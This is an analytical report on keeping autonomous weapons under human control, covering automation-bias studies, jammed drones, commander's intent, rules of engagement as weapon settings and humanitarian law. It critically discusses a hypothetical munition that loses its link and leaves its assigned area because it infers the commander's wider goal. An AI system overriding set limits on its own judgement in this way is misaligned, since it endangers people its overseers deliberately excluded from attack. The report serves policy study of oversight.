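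Australian researchers found that AI labels did not significantly raise or lower how often participants decided correctly whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets and trainee officers play the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had false ones and some had none. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which operators feel confident in what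 they see.

Differences in how well people could check the machine could explain much of this disagreement. Holbrook's participants could compare the robot's assessment only with a fading memory, while the Australian trainees could watch the person on the screen. Expertise and motivation probably matter too. Outside the military, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts working on tasks within their expertise, whereas many of the others used paid online workers who had no stake in what they were judging.

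A short introductory course in AI could, however, leave operators too trusting. In an earlier version of the aircraft test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. According to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people also make more errors from automation bias when the automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Operators may therefore be badly prepared for the rare mistakes of a munition that is almost always right.

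These experiments support cautious confidence in trained people who have a clear view and some time, but the hurried target reviews reported from Gaza took place under very different conditions. Participants also had to respond to a recommendation, whereas the supervisor of an autonomous weapon must intervene to stop it from going ahead. The typical error in supervision would be failing to intervene, and the West Point experiment could not measure such errors of omission.

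### After the radio link is lost

Jamming can leave a weapon without a human supervisor. An analyst from Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment told 24 Канал that Ukrainian drones can increasingly finish a mission after Russian jamming has cut the link to the operator (*Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, reports that Russia also uses drones and missiles that lock on to targets and keep guiding themselves without a link.

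How much the operator has decided when the link breaks depends on the weapon. If the operator has already marked a particular tank, the drone only has to follow it. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous merely because it locks on to a predefined target. The operator has chosen the target and loses only the chance to abort. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 m, and if an ambulance pulls up beside the tank during that time, nobody can call off the strike.

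Some drones may have no control link at all. In July 2026 Litnarovych, in *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*, reported on a Russian Molniya attack drone that had hit a Ukrainian facility. It carried a camera and a computer but lacked the usual control antenna. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, saw it as a sign that navigation, target acquisition and attack would all become fully autonomous. But the missing antenna does not prove that the drone selected its own target. The facility was a fixed target, so an operator could have chosen it before launch. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by matching camera images of the ground to stored images.

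Katola (2026) makes a more direct claim in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI software, in the wreckage, along with unencrypted object-recognition code. A drone can use such code either to follow a target that an operator has marked or to find a new one, so the code's presence alone does not show whether a person or the drone chose the target. But because the code was readable, investigators could learn what the drone had been set to look for.

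According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, Ukrainian intelligence also reports Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and select targets by themselves. If such a weapon has no link to its operator, the operator's last decision is to launch it.

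## How commander's intent reaches a machine

An operator who launches an autonomous weapon is carrying out part of someone else's plan. The commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, guides soldiers when that plan no longer fits the situation. The munition in the bridge mission receives an area, a time limit and a target profile, but not the commander's reason for the attack.

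### Mission command

Intent statements are part of mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. It began in the Prussian army, which reformed itself after Napoleon defeated it at Jena. The reformers saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, believed that no plan holds with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force.

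According to the US Department of the Army's *Mission Command* (2019), an intent statement may contain a purpose, key tasks and an end state. The purpose explains how the operation serves the higher commander's plan. Key tasks are things the force as a whole must do, such as controlling a piece of terrain. The end state describes the conditions the commander wants when the operation ends, for friendly forces, the enemy, the terrain and civilians. Commanders write the statement themselves, keep it to a short paragraph and deliver it in person if they can. Soldiers two levels down should find it easy to remember.

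For the bridge mission, the purpose might be to let a brigade cross the river in two days. The key tasks would be to destroy enemy armour near the crossing and keep the bridge fit for heavy vehicles. The end state would be an open road for the brigade, with no enemy armour threatening it.

Subordinates have a duty to use their initiative when they have no orders, when their orders no longer fit, or when an unexpected threat or opportunity appears. If there is time, they should contact the commander first. If they cannot reach the commander, or would miss a brief opportunity by waiting, the Department of the Army says they "must depart from their orders". Before acting, they should ask whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the wider operation.

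American paratroopers acted on their commander's intent in Sicily in July 1943. They were supposed to form a buffer ahead of a landing from the sea, but winds of up to 40 knots blew them far from their drop zones. Their detailed orders were now of little use, but they still knew the purpose of the operation. Small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked enemy positions wherever they had landed. Some German reports overestimated their numbers by a factor of ten.

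Under the doctrine, commanders keep tighter control when units must coordinate closely, when the legal or ethical situation is unclear, and when trust, training or shared understanding is low. They can delegate authority but not responsibility.

### What the settings leave out

An autonomous munition would strike a tank on a bridge, but a gunner who knew that a brigade needed the bridge would wait until the tank had left it. A unit that understands the intent can prevent this strike by programming a no-strike zone around the bridge before launch.

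This setting captures only one consequence of the intent. Suppose an armoured engineering vehicle stops on the bridge and its crew begins attaching demolition charges. The gunner would attack, preferably with something too small to damage the bridge. The restriction meant to save the bridge would keep the munition from attacking, and the commander would lose the bridge. Without the zone, however, the munition would again strike tanks that were merely crossing.

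More generally, let *x* stand for what the munition can measure, here "armoured vehicle on the bridge", and *u* for relevant facts it cannot measure, here whether the crew is laying charges. The right action under the commander's intent, *a*(*x*, *u*), depends on both, but the settings fix an action *s*(*x*) that depends only on *x*. If two situations have the same *x* but require different actions, any choice of *s* will be wrong in at least one of them. If one in ten armoured vehicles on the bridge has come to destroy it, even the better setting, "hold fire", is wrong one time in ten.

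A better sensor can move a fact from *u* to *x*, but only if someone foresaw that the fact would matter. Some relevant facts lie far outside the area. If engineers finish a floating bridge 10 km upstream, the commander may no longer need the old one, and no sensor on the munition will detect this change of plan.

Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compare an autonomous system to a platoon of US Marines. Both have some freedom in how they carry out a mission, within limits set by others. The comparison works for the limits, since a geographic restriction in software does the same job as a boundary in an order. But a Marine can also notice when a boundary no longer serves its purpose. British doctrine from 2018, which Cherry and Johnson quote, reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent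 and direction". The munition would not qualify, even though it selects and attacks targets by itself.

### Control as responsible command

One answer is that the machine does not need to know the commander's intent, as long as the commander can set suitable limits. In 2021, Miller's *Command Responsibility* defined meaningful human control as whatever control a commander needs to command responsibly. Miller, a US Army lawyer, points out that commanders do not control each soldier's trigger either. The law expects them to take necessary and reasonable measures against violations by their forces, and they may be criminally liable if they knew or should have known about a problem and failed to act.

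Miller derives three design requirements from this. Commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do and explain this to their forces. They must be able to limit at least where and when it operates. And they must be able to find out why it did something unexpected.

Miller's example is an anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and put up roadblocks. Closer to a town, the commander might also need to program the weapon with areas where it may not fire. If the weapon cannot reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles in the town, a person may have to supervise it. Where the enemy might jam its communications link, the commander decides beforehand whether the weapon should keep attacking or stop if it is cut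 off.

The weapon then attacks whatever it identifies as a tank within these limits. It isn't given the purpose of the attack, so the commander has to work out which limits will serve that purpose. Miller's three requirements don't guarantee that the commander will choose the right ones. The munition that breaks the bridge could meet all three requirements, because the commander might understand it well, limit where and when it operates, and be able to investigate the strike afterwards. The strike would also be lawful. Command responsibility concerns violations of humanitarian law, so a definition of control based on it does more to prevent violations than to protect the commander's plan.

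Miller also has to account for unforeseeable errors. The first such error may leave no one liable, as when a satellite-guided bomb's guidance fails and it hits a house. The commander must then investigate, and if the error recurs, it is no longer unforeseeable. Whether it has recurred depends on what counts as the same error. If a weapon strikes a school bus in May and a combine harvester in June, investigators could describe these as two new errors or as one failure to recognise large civilian vehicles. They can settle the question only if they can find the cause, which is why Miller thinks lawful use requires AI whose decisions people can reconstruct.

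### Advance control directives

A commander could also give the machine much more detailed instructions. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients state which treatments they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. It would record a commander's decisions for times when a machine acts too fast for people to follow, acts too slowly for them to stay attentive, or is out of contact.

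The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and others. They would simulate scenarios, slowing fast operations and speeding up slow ones so that people could think through each decision. The directive would then list the authorised types of mission and their parameters, the conditions in which the machine may operate, the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. The machine would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, carry out the authorised response and keep a record for the commander.

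A directive for the bridge mission could have the munition spare vehicles crossing the bridge but attack any that stop there for more than two minutes. This would deal with the demolition crew, but the munition would also attack a tank that had broken down, and might destroy the bridge too. Each exception needs another condition, and the number of possible situations grows quickly, from 1,024 with ten yes-or-no facts to more than a million with twenty. Planners can group many of these situations together, but they must first recognise which facts matter.

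Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much of the evidence shows no link to important outcomes, because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways that earlier conversations did not cover. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a few functions that people can plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind or deviate from its authorised actions.

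That reliability is a drawback in circumstances the directive doesn't mention. In a hospital, relatives and doctors work out what the patient would have wanted, but nobody does the equivalent for a machine that cannot deviate from its authorised actions. The directive may include the commander's goals and values, but Devitt does not explain how the machine would use them in a situation that matches none of the scenarios.

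The proposal helps more with meeting the tracing condition, which concerns understanding and responsibility. A commander who signs a directive after many hours of simulation has seen how the machine behaves, and the directive records what they approved. The signature alone would be weak evidence of responsibility, since a commander who received only partial information could not, according to Devitt, be morally responsible for the result.

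### Meaningful human command

The most ambitious proposal is to let the machine interpret the commander's intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues for extending mission command to machines. The commander would state a purpose, an end state, priorities and acceptable risks, and the machine would decide how to carry out the mission within those bounds. It could also divide the mission into parts and delegate them to other machines.

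They illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander gives it a spoken order, and it proposes three routes that trade speed against the risk of detection. The commander chooses the middle option and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if a route change would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle repeats back the main points of the order and sets off. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

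Hepworth and colleagues regard the detour as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show, which is plausible for an ambulance. The equivalent for a weapon would be a munition that loses its communications link and follows a tank out of its assigned area towards the border because it infers that the commander wanted enemy armour destroyed. Relaxing a limit on targets can kill people whom the commander had deliberately excluded from attack, whereas relaxing the ambulance's limit on travel time risks a delay.

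The case for trusting machines with intent is also weak. In 2020 Robert Bunker judged that four principles of mission command (shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative) applied only partly to machines. Hepworth and colleagues change all four ratings to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They draw on their own story to do so, but the vehicle in it interprets the order correctly because they wrote it that way. They concede that a real system would need the intent in a form a machine can act on, and that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's understanding of a mission.

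Their main objection to meaningful human control is that it requires constant supervision, which jamming can prevent and which wastes the machine's speed. This objection applies to definitions that require a person to watch and intervene, but not to tracking, because a machine that actually followed a commander's intent without supervision would satisfy it well.

In mission command, the Department of the Army tells commanders to give subordinates less freedom when shared understanding is low. Nobody can yet measure a machine's understanding, so the same advice favours setting narrow limits on what it may do.

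### Machines that take orders in plain language

The Pentagon is already paying for software of this kind. In January, Breaking Defense (2026) reported on a prize challenge for an "orchestrator", a program that turns plain English into detailed commands for a group of uncrewed vehicles. The prize money is $100 million, according to Defense Daily's *DIU, DAWG, Navy Launch $100 Million Challenge For Autonomous System Control*, and the stated aim is to translate a commander's intent into "machine execution". The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) plans to test entries in a series of increasingly complex tasks.

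Lieutenant General Frank Donovan of the Marine Corps said that people should be able to tell the software the effects they want, along with constraints, timing and priorities. His list omits the purpose. An order such as "Destroy the armour, spare the bridge, finish by noon" fits his description, but it would not help a machine decide what to do about the demolition crew. In theory, the orchestrator would also let service members without special training command the vehicles. That may be reasonable for the interface, but Miller and Devitt both expect commanders to know a weapon's limits in detail before using it.

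Other programs draw up plans. COA-GPT, described in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), is a language model that receives military doctrine as part of its input. A commander enters the mission as text or images and gets possible courses of action within seconds. This saves the staff a lot of time, but speed is not evidence that the plans serve the commander's purpose.

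Researchers have also tested language models in simulated conflicts. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites work in which advanced models played through military crises, produced strategic responses and assessed the risk of escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses a simulation with a fixed catalogue of actions to compare how closely different models follow the law of targeting. Neither kind of test measures whether a model has understood a particular commander, since a model could choose only lawful targets and still destroy a bridge the commander wanted intact.

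A current language model would probably infer from the intent statement that the bridge should survive. It is harder to know whether a weapon would act on that inference when its camera image is blurred, its report is outdated and an enemy is trying to deceive it.

### Human subordinates misread intent too

Demanding perfect understanding from machines would be unfair, because people often misunderstand their commanders. Researchers tested this in four US Army battalions whose commanders had each written an intent statement. The researchers presented two reports of unexpected events and asked each battalion commander what responses to expect from the four company commanders. The company commanders gave their own responses, and the battalion commander judged whether they matched the intent. Only 17 of the 32 responses did (53%), and three of those matched by coincidence.

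This is a low standard for a machine to beat, though the study was small. A mismatched decision could also still be a good one, since a company commander who attacks from the north when the battalion commander expected an attack from the south may still achieve the purpose.

Armies also have ways to catch misunderstandings. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the intent in their own words, and in a back briefing they explain in detail how they plan to carry it out. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe what happened at Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, when units relied on radio instead of briefing each other face to face. In the confusion, an American A-10 aircraft attacked US Marines. A machine can restate its orders too, as the vehicle in the evacuation story does. But a language model may summarise an order perfectly while the software that selects targets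 does something else. The briefing therefore has to test how the whole system would respond to specific situations, such as a vehicle stopping on the bridge, rather than just ask it to state its mission.

Machines that share software can also all make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten gunners each have a 47% chance of misreading an intent statement, independently of one another. The chance that all ten misread it is about 0.05%. If ten munitions with the same error rate run the same software on the same data, they may all misread it together, so the chance that all ten are wrong could be as high as 47%. The average number of errors is the same, but the commander is far more likely to face ten at once. On the other hand, engineers can test the software in thousands of situations before an operation and correct a fault in every copy, which no battalion commander can do with company commanders.

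A commander could let the munition use its interpretation of the intent only to hold fire. Its judgement, like its other restrictions, could then only remove attacks. The munition could spare the bridge even if nobody had set a no-strike zone. If it misread the intent, it might miss tanks it should have hit, but it would not attack anything its settings ruled out. If a zone had been set, the munition could not attack the demolition crew inside it, so the commander would still need a person who could respond.

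## How rules of engagement become limits on a weapon

Subordinates have to work out for themselves what a commander's intent requires. Rules of engagement are easier to pass to a machine because they are already written as permissions and prohibitions, which often specify an area, a distance or a class of target.

Armed forces usually keep the rules for real operations secret. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a public menu of model rules for teaching and exercises, with blanks to fill in. One rule permits attacks on declared hostile forces within a specified area, and another forbids units to come closer than a specified distance to a place. Some countries treat the finished rules as binding orders, while others treat them as guidance.

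### Law, policy and military need

Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* traces American rules to three sources. The law of armed conflict sets a minimum standard for every operation. National policy can add restrictions, for example when a government fights insurgents among a population whose support it needs. Military need depends on the enemy, the terrain and the mission, and affects matters such as which armed groups troops may treat as hostile. In the bridge mission, the law protects the hospital, but the 300 m distance is a policy choice.

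Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law because a government need not use all the freedom the law gives it. It can order its forces to disable a target instead of destroying it, or set a limit on expected civilian deaths. But its policy cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. Humanitarian law binds individuals as well as states, so a soldier who follows a rule that permits such an attack can still break the law.

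National authorities, or the governing body of an organisation such as NATO, authorise the rules. Commanders may tighten them but not loosen them. A commander who needs more freedom must request it from higher authority and wait for authorisation before issuing the new rule to the force. Higher authority can also include a rule that only a named commander may activate. The United States starts from a set of standing rules last updated in 2005. Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, wrote that as many as nine lower levels of command may add detail to them. Soldiers at the end of the chain receive the rules on a pocket card.

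Under the San Remo handbook, forces may do only what the rules authorize, apart from defending themselves. A weapon's settings can easily do the opposite and permit whatever they leave out. If nobody programs in the circle around the hospital, the weapon treats that ground like the rest of the box. To match the handbook, engineers would have to make the weapon hold fire whenever a required setting is missing.

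### Which rules a machine can apply

The table runs from the rules that translate most easily into settings to those that translate worst.

| Rule | Possible setting | What the setting leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Coordinates | Whether the weapon knows its position when the enemy jams satellite navigation |
| Time | A cut-off on a clock | Whether the situation changes before the cut-off |
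| Target class | A target profile | What else fits the profile |
| Weapon-control status | A switch with three positions | How the weapon tells friend from enemy |
| Positive identification | Required sensors and a minimum confidence | Whether a confident match is a lawful target |
| Hostile act | Signs of an attack, such as an incoming missile | Who is attacking, and whether on purpose |
| Hostile intent | None that is adequate | What someone is about to do |

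Weapon-control status is a standard order to air-defence units. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. A machine can store the status as a single value, and that value determines when it may fire at an aircraft it has not identified. An airliner with a broken transponder is at much greater risk under "weapons free" than under "weapons tight".

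Positive identification means establishing with enough certainty that an object is a legitimate target. The model rules list thirteen means of identification, including thermal imaging, magnetic signature and the place a track started, and let drafters specify how many are required. A rule requiring at least two is simple to program, but two sensors are a useful check on each other only if they go wrong for different reasons. The armoured ambulance in the bridge mission could pass such a rule, because it has both the heat and the magnetic signature of a troop carrier.

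One model rule requires visual identification, including with binoculars or periscopes, but the handbook lists thermal and electro-optical sensors separately. Read literally, the rule requires a person to look at the target, so a munition with a camera could not satisfy it by itself.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

Once a government has declared an enemy force hostile, soldiers may, within the law, attack its members because they belong to it, without waiting for a threat. The enemy armour in the bridge mission is in this category. The right to use force against anyone else generally depends on that person's conduct. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers, describes the rules of engagement as a way to control the transition from peacetime to combat operations, and during that transition conduct matters most.

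Cole and colleagues define a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the nation, its forces, or people and property they have orders to protect. Some hostile acts have a clear physical signature. A missile flying at a ship is almost proof of an attack, which helps explain why navies trust automated systems to shoot missiles down. Gunfire is harder to interpret, because a microphone can locate a shot but may not distinguish an ambush from celebratory gunfire at a wedding.

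Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, and requires both the capability and the intention to attack. Possible signs include aiming a weapon, closing to firing range and illuminating a ship with targeting radar. A sensor can detect all of these, but the handbook warns that no checklist can determine whether hostile intent exists.

One reason is that real attackers are rare. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft pass a warship and two of them intend to attack. If 90% of attackers and 5% of the others approach suspiciously, about 1.8 attackers and 50 innocent aircraft will look suspicious on average, so only 3.5% of suspicious aircraft are attackers. If the crew then sends a warning that 95% of attackers and 10% of innocent aircraft ignore, about 26% of those that ignore it are attackers. The warning helps a great deal, but most of the aircraft that ignore it are still innocent. A loitering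 munition usually cannot send a warning, and it cannot fire a warning shot.

Allies also disagree about what counts as a threat. Gaston (2017) describes how most European countries in Afghanistan based self-defence on domestic law and interpreted it narrowly, which limited how their soldiers could respond to ambiguous threats. Additional rules on hostile acts and intent might have filled the gap, but policy or tactical restrictions often made them unavailable. A single threat threshold in software shared by allies could not reflect all these positions.

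Someone who shoots at the munition threatens only property, and under the handbook, drafters must decide whether forces may kill to protect property. An engineer who programmed the munition to strike back in "self-defence" would be making that decision for them.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early way to build such rules into a weapon in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He called the central component an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. Prohibitions come from the laws of war. What Arkin calls obligations come from the rules of engagement and the mission, and they supply the authority to fire. The governor lets an attack through only if two conditions hold:

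- the attack violates no prohibition, and
- at least one obligation calls for it.

A weapon with an empty list of obligations would never fire, which matches the San Remo default. If an attack passes the checks, the software then searches for the weapon and aim point that would do the least civilian damage.

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor in computer simulations. In one, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery and held fire. The simulation told the drone that the place was a cemetery and the people were fighters, so the result shows that the logic worked, but not that a real drone could have established those facts.

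Later work has tested related ideas, mostly away from weapons. In 2014 Alan Winfield's team in Bristol programmed a small robot to keep other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. When one was in danger, the robot reliably saved it. When two were in danger, it wavered for so long in 14 of 33 trials that it saved neither. Duties to act can conflict in this way, unlike Arkin's prohibitions. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called ASIMOV to develop measures of how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready a machine is for it. The need for such a programme suggests that engineers lacked an agreed test.

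As far as is publicly known, weapons in service mostly have simple limits on area, time and target type. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025) still recommends "digitally encoded rules of engagement" for semi-autonomous drones.

### Rules for operators or rules for weapons

Traditional rules of engagement are written for people who already know how to use their weapons. A rule may forbid unobserved artillery fire, for example, but it does not explain how to aim the gun. In the chapter *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021), Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry, concludes that this approach can still work for autonomous weapons and cyber operations, but that armed forces may eventually have to move from "operator-oriented" to "weapon-specific" rules.

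A model rule in the San Remo handbook forbids unobserved indirect fire unless the rules of engagement expressly allow it. Such fire is aimed at a target the aimer cannot see, with nobody watching where it lands. If a munition's video link to its operator fails, the rule forbids an attack if the operator counts as the aimer, but not if the munition does, because the munition can see the target. A weapon-specific rule would remove the doubt by stating that the munition may attack only while an operator receives its video.

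Tobias Vestner, in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thinks rules of engagement are already flexible enough to regulate military AI. The rules could specify where and for which tasks operators may use a system, how closely they must supervise it, and when it must alert them to something unexpected. They could also require a new legal review if an algorithm develops new features.

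Experts at a November 2024 workshop, described in the Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?*, worked through a fictional case and were less sure that rules of engagement are enough. The resulting policy brief, *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the rules as a foundation but finds that AI may need separate, more flexible directives.

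A minister can judge whether 300 m is far enough from a hospital, but probably not whether 92% is the right confidence threshold for a given version of the munition's software in dusty air. So governments could approve the outcome they want, and specialists could write the technical directive and test whether it achieves it.

### A change of rules after launch

Suppose 12 minutes into the bridge mission, the task force commander learns that displaced families have pitched tents around the hospital. The commander widens the forbidden circle from 300 m to 800 m. If the whole circle lies inside the box, the added ring covers about 7% of the box. With ten such munitions in the air, each about to strike one vehicle at random in the previously permitted area, the chance that at least one strike lands in the ring is about 53%.

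A munition without a receiver will keep using the old circle for its remaining 28 minutes. The commander can stop further launches but cannot update the munition already in flight. If the munition accepts only an abort command, the operator can comply with the new rule by ending the mission, but this also gives up targets several kilometres from the tents.

A munition that accepts new settings can continue outside the wider circle. It has to confirm that it received the settings, or the operator will not know which of the ten munitions still have the old circle. It also has to recheck its current target, and if it has already begun its dive from 1 km away, it has 20 seconds to do so before impact.

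Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* makes operators responsible for authorising such updates. Commanders may tighten rules but not loosen them, which suggests how to divide this authority. The software could let any authenticated operator enlarge the circle but require a code from the headquarters that controls the rule to shrink it. An enemy who stole an operator's credentials could then stop attacks but could not bring them closer to the hospital.

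Even with a good radio link, a changed order can arrive too late. A change that started at the top of an American chain of command and spent five minutes at each of nine levels would take 45 minutes, which is longer than the munition's 40-minute flight.

If the link is down, the munition cannot receive changes to the rules. Bell argues that a weapon that loses communication should generally not attack. Bell makes exceptions for contingencies that commanders have checked before launch, within strict limits of area and time, if the weapon can return to base or deactivate itself. The military objection is that the enemy could disarm such a weapon simply by jamming it.

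A permission that expires unless the operator renews it would be a compromise. If it lasted five minutes, the munition could select targets under an outdated rule for at most five minutes, instead of 28. The enemy could still disarm it, but only by jamming its signal until the permission ran out. The right length depends on how much harm a missed message could do. A munition that misses a looser rule spares some tanks, but one that misses this rule could kill the families in the tents. Short permissions therefore make most sense where civilians may move into the area.

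### Recent changes in American policy

Governments can change their rules of engagement quickly without changing the law. In February 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that eased limits on airstrikes and raids outside conventional battlefields and widened the range of people commanders could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. That September, Hegseth told assembled generals and admirals that American forces "don't fight with stupid rules of engagement". He repeated the point on 2 March 2026 when speaking about the war with Iran.

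The speeches are weaker evidence than the directive, because the rules for the Iran war are secret and readers cannot tell from a slogan which of them changed. The effect could still be serious. After a strike on a building in that war, The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* said that if American forces had mistaken the building for a military facility, the issue would be how strict their rules for identifying targets were.

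On 13 March Hegseth went further and promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". No rule of engagement could permit this, because the law requires forces to spare enemies who surrender. On 26 May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, reminded them in a memo to attack only lawful military objectives and to distinguish "between those who fight and those who do not". Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) quotes a spokesman who called the memo a general reminder.

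The legal limits stayed the same, but they depend on the people who apply them. *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) accuses Hegseth of weakening the posts and mechanisms that ensure compliance. In June 2026, US senator Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if the Pentagon's revised policy on autonomous weapons shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. Rules can also become stricter. *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the Israeli army moved approval for strikes in Gaza further up the chain of command in August 2026.

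Loosening a policy can unintentionally remove a legal safeguard from a machine. If the government in the bridge mission dropped the 300 m rule, the hospital would still be legally protected, and a gunner would still know not to attack it. But the 300 m circle may have been the only setting that kept the munition away from the building and the ambulances outside. Planners would need to enter the hospital separately as a legal limit before deleting the circle.

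## What humanitarian law requires of the people behind an attack

Humanitarian law protects the hospital in the bridge mission. The law's main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The drafters had commanders, gunners and pilots in mind, and states and lawyers now disagree about how those people's duties apply when a machine selects the target.

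### States outside the treaty

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The treaty therefore bound neither side in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran.

Customary law still bound both. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, and it applies even to states that have not ratified a treaty containing the same rules. The ICRC pairs the Protocol's articles on distinction, proportionality and precautions with customary rules. Jensen (2020) disagrees with the ICRC about human judgement in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, but accepts that the precautions in Article 57(2) bind every state. States have disputed some details. For example,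 the United States used to reject the presumption that a doubtful target is civilian, but since July 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets.

### Distinction

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as firing without aiming at a specific military objective or using a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

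Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, while a civilian bus contributes by its use, and only while it carries troops. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that such a bus may return to civilian use before an autonomous weapon strikes it. Suppose the bus carries troops for one hour, and someone launches a munition with a 40-minute flight at a random moment in that hour. However well the munition recognises the bus, there is a two-thirds chance that the bus will be civilian again by the end of the flight.

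The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. This restriction would protect the bus, but not necessarily the armoured ambulance. The 2026 Geneva draft dropped it but kept a requirement for human judgement and control.

The status of people is often harder to establish. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who acts for personal gain remains protected, but one who wants to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities and becomes a lawful target while doing so, even though a camera could record the same movements in both cases.

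In the ICRC's view, a user who activates a weapon against troop carriers is making an indiscriminate attack if they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or if they do not know what else might trigger it. Activating a weapon that attacks any hot engine in an area with three armoured vehicles and twelve civilian ones would clearly break this rule.

### Precautions before and during an attack

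Article 57(2)(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. Other parts of the article require attackers to warn civilians if circumstances permit and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, to choose the one least dangerous to civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations.

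The drafters argued about whom this phrase covers. According to Jensen, the Swiss delegation objected that it could burden junior soldiers with decisions that belong to higher ranks, and four other delegations raised similar concerns. Most delegations still wanted a single provision that also covered close combat, in which a junior officer may have to decide about civilians' lives. Some states later declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a particular level of command. A round-table paper from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) finds no reason to read the treaty that way and ties the duty to anyone with the authority and practical ability to take precautions. By that test, an operator who sets the munition's area and can abort its attack has their own duty to take precautions, whatever the commander has approved.

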